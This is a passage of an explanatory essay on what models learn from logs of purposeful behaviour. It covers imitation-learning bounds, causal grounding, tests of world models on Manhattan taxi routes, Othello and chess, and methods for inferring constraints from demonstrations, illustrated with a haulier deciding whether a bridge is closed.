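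Ross and colleagues also give a condition under which the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the trip. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. It is small if the expert could soon put things right, and large if the lorry is wedged in a low tunnel. But $\epsilon$ now has to be the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches, and a log of expert driving may contain few of those. Experienced drivers seldom turn towards the low tunnel, so the log has few examples of how to back out. (The DAgger algorithm, which the same paper introduced, asks the expert what to do in the situations the model gets into.)

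More recent theory shows that cloning doesn't always suffer in this way. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a guarantee in which the length of the trip doesn't appear, under these conditions:

- Training uses the logarithmic loss, the usual one for cloning.
- The policies that the model can represent include the expert's own.
- The model uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do, and doesn't learn a separate rule for each step.
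- The total reward for a trip has a limit $R$ that doesn't grow with the number of steps, such as one point for a delivery on time.

If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the model's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded trips and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could have learned. With a million possible policies, 1,000 trips and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most 14% of the maximum reward, regardless of how many decisions a trip involves.

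This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who start from a given error rate per step, $\epsilon$. The chance of any difference during a trip could then be as high as $T\epsilon$, which grows with the trip's length, $T$. Foster and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, training with the logarithmic loss bounds that chance for the whole trip, and that the bound depends on the number of trips in the log, not on their length.

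If some of the conditions fail, longer trips need more data. The table shows how the upper bounds on the number of recorded trips needed for a given accuracy grow with the number of steps $T$.

| Expert and model | Total reward has a fixed limit | Reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent expert, same parameters throughout | No growth | In proportion to $T$ |
| Consistent expert, separate rule for each step | In proportion to $T$ | In proportion to $T^2$ |
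| Expert who varies, same parameters throughout | No growth | In proportion to $T^2$ |

Querying the expert during training doesn't in general improve on these rates when the model uses the same parameters throughout, though it can when the model uses separate rules.

Human decision logs probably belong in the bottom row, because two drivers in the same recorded situation often do different things. It is also doubtful that the model can represent a human expert's policy, as the guarantee requires. If drivers listened to radio reports about ice and the log omits them, no policy that uses only the log's columns can reproduce what the drivers did. Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with trained programs as the experts. Relative to the expert, the clones did no worse over longer runs, and in the game they did slightly better. But those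 experts didn't use any information that the log omitted. The guarantee also compares the model with the expert in the environment where the expert was recorded, so it doesn't apply once the council closes a road.

### When two causal models fit the same data

Even a model that correctly predicts the effect of every available decision can go wrong when something else changes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an AI system that picks whichever decision has the highest expected value according to an internal causal model, and ask how well an observer can predict its choices in a new environment. They give grounding a formal definition. Let $P_d(V)$ be the true probabilities of all the recorded variables $V$ when someone takes decision $d$, and $\hat P_d(V)$ the probabilities according to the system's model. The system is grounded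 in an environment if

$$\hat P_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d$$

In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure, which has two levels, also affects the disease. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. The system is grounded, so it correctly predicts that 40% of patients do well on treatment 0 and 60% on treatment 1, and it also gets the blood pressure readings right. The hospital wants to use it for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

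Bellot and colleagues write down two causal models (A and B in the table) that both fit everything the hospital has observed but differ in what they imply about patients on the second drug.

| Share of patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug, models A and B | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, model A | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, model B | 80% | 40% |

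Two of the five types have blood pressure at level 1 even without the second drug, so the drug changes nothing for them and models A and B agree about them. The other three types have never had that blood pressure, so the data don't show how they would respond. In model A, treatment 1 works for two of these three types and treatment 0 works for none. In model B, treatment 0 works for all three and treatment 1 works for none. A system with model A would therefore choose treatment 1 and a system with model B would choose treatment 0, although both are grounded in the original hospital.

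Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when the data are enough to rule a decision out. For an outcome that is either good ($Y=1$) or bad, with no other information about the patient, their condition for ruling out $d^*$ when something fixes a variable at $z$ is that some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(Y=1, z) > P_{d^*}(Y=1, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

The left side is the share of all patients who already have the value $z$ and do well on $d$. This is the worst case for $d$, in which $d$ fails everyone else. The right side is the best case for $d^*$, in which $d^*$ works for everyone else. In the example, treatment 1 helps at least 40% of patients and treatment 0 could help up to 80%, so the data can't rule out treatment 0. They can't rule out treatment 1 either.

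The result would be different if the second drug changed less. Suppose 90% of patients already had blood pressure at level 1, and among them treatment 1 worked for 80% and treatment 0 for 60%. Treatment 1 would then help at least 72% of all patients and treatment 0 at most 64%, which rules out treatment 0. If only 40% of patients were at that level, with the same success rates, treatment 1 would help at least 32% of all patients and treatment 0 at most 84%, so treatment 0 could not be ruled out.

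The paper also shows that if the observer knows only that the causes of blood pressure will change, but not how, no data from the original hospital can rule out any decision. Data from additional environments or knowledge of which variables share hidden causes can narrow the range. The range widens if the system is only approximately grounded. In the example, treatment 1 could be worse than treatment 0 by up to 40 percentage points with exact grounding, and by up to 55 points if the model's probabilities may be off by 0.1 on a standard measure of distance.

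Some questions stay open even if conditions don't change. One is what share of patients are harmed by treatment 1, meaning they would have done well on treatment 0 but don't on treatment 1. Nobody sees the same patient's outcome under both treatments, so the bounds that Bellot and colleagues derive only place this share between 0 and 40%. In their constructed example, the true share is 20%.

All of this assumes that the observer knows $P_d(V)$ for every decision, but most decision logs do not contain enough information to determine it. The observer can calculate it from ordinary behaviour if the log has full coverage and records every confounder, such as a doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks. The medical example is therefore a favourable case, and a typical log will be compatible with a wider range of causal models.

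### What doing well under change would require

Conversely, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, regardless of the agent's architecture or training. They add that one could use this model to find good policies for other goals in the same environment.

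The medical example helps show why. Suppose a random share $s$ of patients takes the second drug, and the agent knows $s$ but not which patients they are. If model A is true, treatment 1 is better whatever the share. If model B is true, treatment 1 helps a fraction $0.6 - 0.2s$ of patients and treatment 0 helps $0.4 + 0.4s$, so the better choice switches when $s$ passes one third. An agent that chooses correctly at every share must behave differently under the two models, so it must have the information that distinguishes A from B. An observer could recover some of that information from where the agent switches. As the observer sees the agent respond to more kinds of change, the switching points determine more of the causal model.

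*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar theorem for agents that can achieve many different goals, and an algorithm for recovering a world model from such an agent. It also proves that an optimal agent concerned only with the immediate result need not learn how probable each outcome of its actions is. For example, a dispatcher who only has to get a lorry past the next junction needs to know which road is more likely to be clear, but not how likely. The paper contrasts these results with older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, which show that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it had beliefs and a utility function, but those beliefs need not be accurate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this work with theorems on robust decisions under uncertainty.

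These theorems apply to models that perform well across many changes or goals. A close fit to one log doesn't establish that, so the theorems don't imply that a model acquires a causal model by imitating people well. Suppose the doctors in the example know whether A or B is true. Before the second drug arrives, they prefer treatment 1 either way, so their logs look the same, and a clone trained on either log learns to prefer treatment 1. When every patient takes the second drug, the clone is still right if A is true. If B is true, the doctors would switch treatments and help 80% of patients, while the clone would stay with treatment 1 and help 40%. The clone couldn't learn the doctors' causal knowledge from the log because that knowledge never affected the choices recorded there.

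A log from many hospitals, some of which already use the second drug, would be more informative. If B is true, doctors at the hospitals using the drug choose treatment 0 when enough of their patients take it, and a model that fits the whole log has to make the same switch. But if those hospitals supply few of the rows, a model can get their choices wrong and still fit most of the log, as with the rare bridge crossings. A model might also have learned about the drug from another source, such as medical textbooks in its training data, but then the textbooks, not the log, would have prepared it for the change.

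## Tests on maps and board games, where the true rules are known

A street map shows every legal turn, so researchers can use one to check what a model has learned from a log of routes.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each taxi ride as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north, north-west, east". They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. The training data did not include the map. The feasible set at each step is the streets that leave the current intersection, and the typical intersection has only two.

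There were three sets of training routes:

- Shortest paths: 2.9 million routes, each the shortest way between the pick-up and drop-off points of a real taxi ride in early 2014.
- Noisy shortest paths: 31 million routes between such points, computed after adding random delays to the streets to imitate traffic.
- Random walks: 91 million routes that start at a random intersection and take a random legal street at each step.

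Only the pick-up and drop-off points came from real rides, and the random walks didn't use those either. A computer chose every turn, so the routes don't reflect drivers who dislike a road, don't know about it or make mistakes. The study therefore tests what models learn from purposeful and random behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about what they learn from logs of real driving. Records of actual delivery routes are better evidence for that.

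By the usual measures, all three models did very well. Nearly 100% of their predicted next turns were legal. When asked for a route between two points they had not seen paired in training, they produced a valid one 96–99% of the time. The shortest-path model found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

### Measuring more than the next turn

A high share of legal next moves can be weak evidence that a model has learned the rules. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, without seeing the board, makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards. It can make an illegal move only after a column has filled up.

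They therefore compare longer sequences of moves in two ways. One is the compression test, which uses pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model that has learned the map should accept the same ones after each. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after the first route. The pair passes only if the model gives every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second route. Compression precision is roughly the share of pairs that pass.

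The distinction test takes two routes that end in different situations. Perhaps "north, then east" is possible from one intersection but not from the other. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal after route $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, and let $L(s)$ be the continuations that the model accepts after route $s$. Then

$$\text{distinction recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L(s_1) \setminus L(s_2))|}{|B|}$$

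Distinction recall is the share of real differences on the map that the model's probabilities reflect. Distinction precision is the share of differences in the model's probabilities that match real differences on the map.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
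| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two models' low recall comes partly from the test itself. A perfect copy of a driver who always takes the shortest path would give a legal but roundabout turn a probability near zero, the same as a turn into a wall. A model can therefore imitate well and still score low, but the low score does show that nobody could identify the feasible set from its probabilities.

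The results also depend on the 1% threshold. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the random-walk model scored 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on distinction recall, which looks much better than the figures in the table. At one in a million, compression rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11, because the model then accepted many turns that don't exist. The shortest-path model was poor at telling situations apart at every threshold tested.

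Detours are a more practical test and don't need a threshold. Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's turn with another legal one with a fixed probability at each step, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With random detours at 10% of steps, the share of valid routes fell to 8% for the shortest-path model and 3% for the noisy one, but stayed near 100% for the random-walk model. Detours at just 1% of steps cut the shortest-path model's share to 69%. The random-walk model had trouble only in much harsher conditions, with 51% of its routes valid when the experimenters forced the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability at 75% of steps.

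### Championship games and synthetic games

Championship games of Othello, in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, are closer to a real decision log because people chose the moves. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models, one trained on championship games and the other on computer-generated games. Both nearly always predict legal moves, but the championship model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, compared with 0.98 and 1.00 for the other model. The detour results resemble those from Manhattan.

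| Share of routes or games that stay valid | No detours | 1% random detours | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Manhattan, noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Othello, championship games | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

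The researchers used existing Othello models, so they couldn't match the amount of training data, which may explain some of the gap.

### Why purposeful choices reveal less

An option's absence from a log is evidence of a constraint only if people would have taken the option fairly often had it been open. If drivers would use an open exit on a fraction $q$ of their visits to an intersection, independently each time, the chance that it never appears in $n$ visits is $(1-q)^n$.

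Suppose an intersection has three exits and the log contains 20 visits. If drivers choose at random, the chance that a given exit never appears is $(2/3)^{20}$, or about 0.03%, so a road missing from the log almost certainly doesn't exist. If drivers instead take the shortest route, and a given exit is on that route for only one visit in 1,000, the chance that it never appears is 98%. Its absence is then almost no evidence that the road doesn't exist. The haulier's bridge poses the same problem, because sensible drivers avoid both closed roads and slow ones.

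More data from people pursuing goals can help if those goals vary enough. With 20,000 visits, the rare exit would appear about 20 times. But a road that is never on anyone's best route won't appear however long the log is, and drivers may need that road when another one closes.

The simulation leaves out the expense and danger of random behaviour. A firm can't send lorries round a city at random to improve its training data, especially over a bridge that may be too weak. Real drivers probably fall between the two extremes, because they get lost, try short cuts and disagree about the best route.

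### Does the random-walk model have a map?

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even their best model was far from recovering the street map. When they reconstructed a map from the model's routes, some streets ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers above other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes didn't look random.

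But a model with a perfect map can also attempt turns into streets that don't exist if it loses track of the taxi's position. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue that this is roughly what happens in the random-walk model. They examined its internal activity, which at each layer is a list of 1,600 numbers, and averaged these numbers over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for it. They then used the best-matching pattern to identify the taxi's position in new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was correct on at least 90% of visits.

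Information that can be read out of a model may not affect what the model does, so the researchers also edited the model's activity. They picked pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but in different directions. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the activity and added the second's. If the patterns guide the model's choices, the model should make the turn that would be right from the second intersection. It did so in 93% of 200 scenes, compared with none without the edit and 8% with randomly chosen patterns.

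They tested the streets in a similar way, by inserting the pattern for one intersection and then giving the model a turn. The correct next intersection's pattern grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. When they removed the part of the activity that represents the direction of the destination, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but arrivals at the most distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%. The model's information about which streets exist is therefore at least partly separate from its information about which way to go.

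The model can make illegal turns even with a good map because its patterns for different intersections overlap. The patterns for about 4,500 intersections mostly share 244 dimensions. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may then choose a turn that is legal only there. This happens most on rides that have already taken at least 60 moves but are still at least 20 from the destination. These steps make up only 0.1% of steps in rides like the training ones, because random walks usually end fairly close to where they began. In the rides used to test the map, they make up 5.4% of steps and 57% of the illegal moves.

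Forced detours put the taxi in the same unfamiliar situations. Beckmann and colleagues repeated the harshest detour test on 10,000 rides. The model made an illegal move on 25.6% of them and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7%. It reached the destination on the remaining 63.6%, better than the 51% in the original study but still poor.

They also reinterpret the compression score. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the model's activity correctly indicated the shared intersection after both routes, even though 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Much of the score therefore seems to depend on how difficult the rest of the ride is, rather than on whether the model represents the two routes as leading to the same place.

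The most direct evidence for their explanation comes from reinforcing the correct position after every move. As predicted, this raised the share of rides with only legal moves in the map test from 91.5% to 97.3%, arrivals in the detour test from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. However, more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so either the reinforcement doesn't fully correct the lost position or losing track of position is only part of the problem.

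Vafa and colleagues have shown that legal next turns and efficient routes don't guarantee that a model will cope with detours, and the reanalysis doesn't change that finding. A passenger can end up on the same wrong street whether the model has a bad map or has a good map but loses track of its position. But the remedy depends on the cause. A model with a bad map needs better information about the streets, while this model might need more practice on long rides.

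The dispute is about the random-walk model. On the two purposeful models, the reanalysis supports the original conclusion.

| Training routes | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersection predicted from activity | All legal turns correct | Arrivals in harshest detour test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 0.2% |
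| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 63.1% |

The first column may make the shortest-path model look worse than it is. Beckmann and colleagues found that a more flexible method could read the model's current position correctly 92% of the time. But editing the position with that method changed the next turn as intended in only about 20% of scenes, so most of this information seems to have little influence on the model's choices. Both purposeful models learned to represent the direction of the destination almost as accurately as the random-walk model, which makes sense because a shortest-path log contains plenty of evidence about that direction.

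Differences in model size and training don't easily explain the gap. The shortest-path model was much smaller than the others and had far less data. But the noisy shortest-path model was the same size as the random-walk model and was trained on more tokens (single turns or place names), about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion. It was trained on fewer distinct routes, though, because its total came from five passes through the same data.

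### Changing the training method

A better training method might help models learn more from purposeful routes. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on the Manhattan shortest paths to predict up to eight moves at once instead of one. Two histories that lead to the same future should then produce similar internal activity, which is roughly what the compression test checks.

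The method can teach a model shortcuts that may not exist, which they demonstrate with two tiny routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. When they trained a simple model to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened the link from A to D, which appears in neither route, because C and D both lead to E and the training signal doesn't clearly distinguish them. To counteract this, they added a penalty for differences between the model's forecast of its own later activity and its activity after following the recorded moves.

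Their best version improved compression from 0.108 to 0.143 and raised the share of valid routes with 1% detours from 69% to 73%, but distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29. These changes are small compared with the effect of different data, since the random-walk model in the original study scored 0.50 on compression and completed 99% of routes with 1% detours.

### Chess

In chess, the contrast between purposeful and random data is less clear. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained models on lists of moves from human games, games by the chess program Stockfish, and random legal games. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the most data predicted legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time. The researchers then tested each model against an adversary that played White and chose each of its legal moves to maximise the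 probability the model gave to some illegal reply.

Every model made some illegal moves, but the one trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess made them less often than the one trained on 10 million random games. Starting from openings like those in its training data, the human-game model made an illegal move in just under 40% of games against this adversary, compared with 97% for the random-game model. Against an opponent that moved at random, the figures were 11% and 67%.

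Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the human-game model looks reliable because it plays good moves, which keep the game in positions similar to those it was trained on. When they started games with 30 random moves by each player, the adversary's success rate against it rose to 86%. They also point out that training on the next move can't teach a model to distinguish illegal moves from merely bad ones, because strong players make neither.

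Even 86% is below the random-game model's 97%, so this experiment doesn't reproduce the advantage of random data seen in Manhattan and Othello. The amount of data seems to matter a great deal. A model trained on only 500,000 high-quality human games made an illegal move in 82% of games against the random opponent, and one trained on 500,000 random games did so in 95%. The results may differ from Manhattan's partly because the rules of chess are the same everywhere on the board. Every game contains evidence about how bishops move, but a log that never uses a particular street usually has no evidence about it. That can't be the full explanation, because Othello also has general rules and its model trained on championship games did badly.

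Training models on the feasible set didn't fully solve the problem either. Balogh and Jelasity trained some models to predict every legal move at each step, information that a decision log lacks. Many of these models failed once games passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

As in Manhattan, some of the difficulty seems to come from keeping track of the position. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) avoided this in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* by showing their model the current board at every move. The positions came mostly from human games on Lichess, but for each one the model saw only the move that Stockfish rated best and learned to imitate it. The experiment therefore tests learning from purposeful choices, but it isn't a clean test of learning from human ones.

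The researchers removed from the training data every board where a player had more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, and every board where a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the model on these unfamiliar boards and on rearranged starting positions.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56% |
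| Extra pieces of one type | 97% | 30% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 98% | 31% |
| Rearranged starting positions (Chess960) | 96% | 23% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90% | 2% |

The model mostly followed the rules on boards unlike any in its training data, so a large record of good choices can be enough to learn general constraints when the model is given the current situation. On unfamiliar puzzles, all four of its illegal moves involved pinned pieces, which a player can't move without exposing the king. Some of the drop in agreement with Stockfish is harmless, because a starting position has many good moves. On the boards crowded with knights, however, the model's choice was among Stockfish's ten best moves only 14% of the time.

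The model was also much better at making legal moves than good ones in Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. About 96% of the model's moves were legal, but it came last in a tournament against five weakened versions of a chess program.

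## Inferring constraints from demonstrations in simulation

Researchers had to probe the Manhattan and chess models to find out which moves those models treated as possible. Constraint inference instead produces an explicit list of what was ruled out. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method that much later work builds on. It has four steps:

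1. The analyst writes down a model of the environment without the unknown constraints. A general model of cars might allow speeds of 500 km/h, although the law limits one particular road to 100 km/h.
2. The analyst supplies the demonstrator's reward, such as a preference for short routes.
3. A program predicts how often someone with that reward would take each route if nothing were off limits.
4. The program looks for something that appears often in the predictions but never in the demonstrations, adds it to the list of constraints, and returns to step 3.

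The constraint can be on a state (one square of a map), an action (turning left) or a feature (any road with a toll).

The predictions use the usual choice formula, applied to whole routes. A permitted route $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has probability

$$P(\xi) = \frac{\exp(R(\xi))}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $\exp(R)$ over all permitted routes. A new constraint removes some routes from that sum. If those routes had a combined probability of $p$, each remaining route becomes $1/(1-p)$ times as likely. A record of $N$ demonstrations that all avoid the removed routes becomes $(1-p)^{-N}$ times as likely. At each step, the program therefore picks the constraint with the largest $p$ that no demonstration contradicts.

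Suppose an unconstrained agent would cross a certain cell on 30% of trips, and twenty demonstrations all avoid it. If the cell were open, the chance that all twenty would avoid it is $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008. The demonstrations are therefore about 1,250 times as likely if the cell is forbidden as if it is open. The probability that the cell is open also depends on what else might keep people out of it, so it is not simply 0.0008.

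Forbidding everything that nobody did would make the recorded demonstrations even more likely, but it would also rule out much that is allowed. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time and stop when the next one improves the fit by less than a threshold. They prove that this method removes at least 63% as much of the predicted traffic as the best list of the same length would. The improvement from adding a constraint equals $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of predicted routes that the constraint would rule out. With their usual threshold of 0.1, the program never forbids anything that appears in fewer than about 9.5% of the predicted routes. More demonstrations don't lower this cutoff, because the improvement is an average per demonstration.

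The test used a 9-by-9 grid, where a simulated agent travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and preferred short routes. From 100 demonstrations, the program found constraints of all three kinds, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that an agent heading right would hardly ever make anyway. False constraints became rarer with more demonstrations and more common with a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints could match the observed routes closely even though many of them were false.

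In a small test in the same paper, sixteen volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares, and the program correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the room. It didn't mark every blocked square, but the ones it marked were enough to make the rest unlikely to be on anyone's route. It also wrongly marked three free squares.

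### When a high cost looks like a ban

Twenty trips that avoid the bridge are strong evidence that drivers don't cross freely, but only weak evidence that there is a ban rather than a high toll. If a toll cuts crossings from 30% of trips to 1%, the chance of seeing no crossings in twenty trips is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. Under a ban the chance is 100%, which is only 1.2 times as high. It would take about 230 trips without a crossing for the record to be ten times as likely under a ban as under the toll.

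This matters when someone uses the result in a new setting. We adapt an example from the survey by Liu and colleagues. Suppose the bridge route is worth 10 to a driver and the ring road 9, but drivers always take the ring road. One model learns that the bridge is closed. Another learns a penalty of 1.5 for crossing, which lowers the bridge route's value to 8.5. Both models predict the log equally well. Roadworks then reduce the value of the ring road to 8. The first model still selects the ring road, while the second now selects the bridge. Crossing is illegal if the bridge is closed, but if there was only a toll, taking the ring road wastes time.

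The method also needs the right reward. Suppose drivers hate the wind on the bridge so much that they would cross on only 2% of trips even if it were open to everyone. The chance of twenty trips without a crossing is then 67%, so their absence is almost no evidence of a ban. But if the analyst assumes that drivers care only about time, the program still predicts crossings on 30% of trips and adds a ban to its list.

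The experiment with the volunteers largely avoided this problem because Scobee and Sastry first recorded people walking through the empty room. They estimated the reward from those walks, which gave them a measure of people's habits without the obstacle. A haulier with a log from before the council closed the bridge could do something similar. Anything else that changed in the meantime, such as the price of fuel, could still look like a new constraint.

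Rule-breaking causes the opposite error. The program can infer a ban only if no demonstration violates it, so it misses the ban if even one driver crosses illegally or with a permit that the log omits. Scobee and Sastry suggest relaxing this requirement in future work.

### Neural networks and new robots

A list of squares works for a small grid but not for a robot whose position and joint angles vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list with a neural network that scores each combination of state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). An agent in a simulator first learns by trial and error to collect as much of the known reward as it can within the current constraints. The researchers then adjust the network to raise the scores of what the expert did and lower the scores of what the agent did. They repeat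 these two stages until the agent behaves like the expert. A penalty on low scores keeps the network from forbidding too much.

The method doesn't require equations describing the environment, but the agent must be able to practise in it. Anwar and colleagues mention learning from logs alone as an extension for cases such as industrial plants, where even a simulator is hard to build.

One experiment used two simulated walking robots that earned reward for distance and could walk backwards more easily than forwards. The constraint was an invisible wall three units behind the starting point. The new method matched the expert on both robots, and so did a simpler method that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever something looks forbidden.

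The two methods produced different results when the researchers transferred the constraints learned from one robot, the Ant, to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a different robot that earned reward for moving in a circle. Both robots reached expert-level performance with the new method's constraints. With the simpler method's constraints, they never broke the true rule but earned less reward than agents that ignored it completely, apparently because the method had forbidden too much. Its success on the original robot was therefore poor evidence that it had found the true constraint.

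This is good evidence that a learned constraint can transfer to a new body or a new goal, but the conditions were favourable. The wall stayed in the same place, the demonstrator was a program, and the analysts knew each robot's reward.

### A benchmark with a known answer

In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) compared four methods on five simulated robots and a highway-driving task. They tested each learned constraint indirectly, by training an agent to obey it and counting how often the agent broke the true constraint.

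The penalty method subtracts a penalty from the reward, as in the earlier experiment. The classifier method learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. The maximum entropy method is the approach of Scobee and Sastry, and of Anwar and colleagues. The fourth method, which was new, estimates a distribution over possible constraints and makes the agent obey every constraint sampled from it. The table shows the share of 100 test runs in which the agent broke the true constraint.

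| Task | Penalty | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed limit | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, minimum distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

No method was best on every task, and each broke the true constraint in more than half of the runs on at least one task. The 40% figure for maximum entropy on the Half-Cheetah is surprising because Anwar and colleagues reported expert-level results with the same limit on the same type of robot. The benchmark uses some adjusted rewards, which might explain part of the difference.

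A low percentage of violations can also be misleading, since a car that hardly moves will never break a speed limit. The penalty method had the fewest violations on the highway but produced poor driving. When the constraint was a speed limit, its average reward before any violation was −19.3, compared with +0.97 for the maximum entropy method.

In the highway task, the demonstrator was a trained program rather than a human driver. Liu and colleagues took 3,041 traffic scenes from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and let the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths. They trained the program to stay below 40 metres per second in one version of the task and at least 20 metres from other cars in the other. They explain that nobody knows the exact constraints that real drivers follow, so they could not have checked whether the inferred constraints were correct. The results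 therefore show how well the methods recover an artificial rule in realistic traffic.

In the benchmark's Half-Cheetah task, the researchers also added random actions so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the rule. The agents trained on them broke it more often as that share rose. Maximum entropy was the most robust method, but even it became much worse at 80%. When the highway demonstrator had to obey both limits at once, the learned agents earned far less reward than with a single limit but broke the rules about as often.

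In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), every method tested on HighD inferred that drivers must leave a larger gap at higher speeds, equivalent to about 3 to 4.5 seconds of travel between the centres of the two cars. At 20 metres per second, all the methods gave a gap of 60–80 metres. Close to 40 metres per second, the paper's own method gave 125–150 metres and the others gave 160–180. A gap that grows with speed is plausible, but agreement between the methods doesn't show whether drivers feel bound by it as a limit or just find that distance comfortable.

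### Working with more than one possible constraint

Since several constraints usually fit the same demonstrations, one option is to build a conservative set of safe behaviour, as Lindner and colleagues do without knowing the rewards. The reasoning is fairly simple when the constraint is a budget for average cost. Liu and colleagues point out that this type of constraint is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two drivers' habits both stay within the budget, a firm that tosses a coin each morning to decide whose habits to follow also stays within it, even if the firm doesn't know the costs or what either driver wanted.

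The drawback of this caution is that anything outside the mix of observed behaviour counts as unsafe. If nobody in the log crosses the bridge, no mixture of the logged behaviour includes crossing it, so the firm would never find out that the bridge was open.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the user control the amount of caution by choosing a confidence level. The method aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. With few demonstrations, it should forbid more. At 70% confidence, the paper reports fewer violations and higher rewards than the other methods on the two highway tasks, so the extra caution didn't make the driving worse on those tasks.

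Yue and colleagues instead keep every constraint that fits the demonstrations and explore to narrow the set. For the haulier, this would mean keeping both "closed" and "expensive" as possibilities until a new observation ruled one out. This seems to represent the log more accurately, but a firm that has to dispatch a lorry today still needs a rule for what to do in the meantime.

Demonstrations with different goals can supply some of the missing evidence. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses several tasks, each with its own known reward, to infer one shared constraint. If only lorries carrying cheap, non-urgent freight avoid the bridge, a toll is a likely reason. If lorries carrying urgent medical supplies avoid it too, a ban becomes more plausible, because those drivers would probably have paid the toll.

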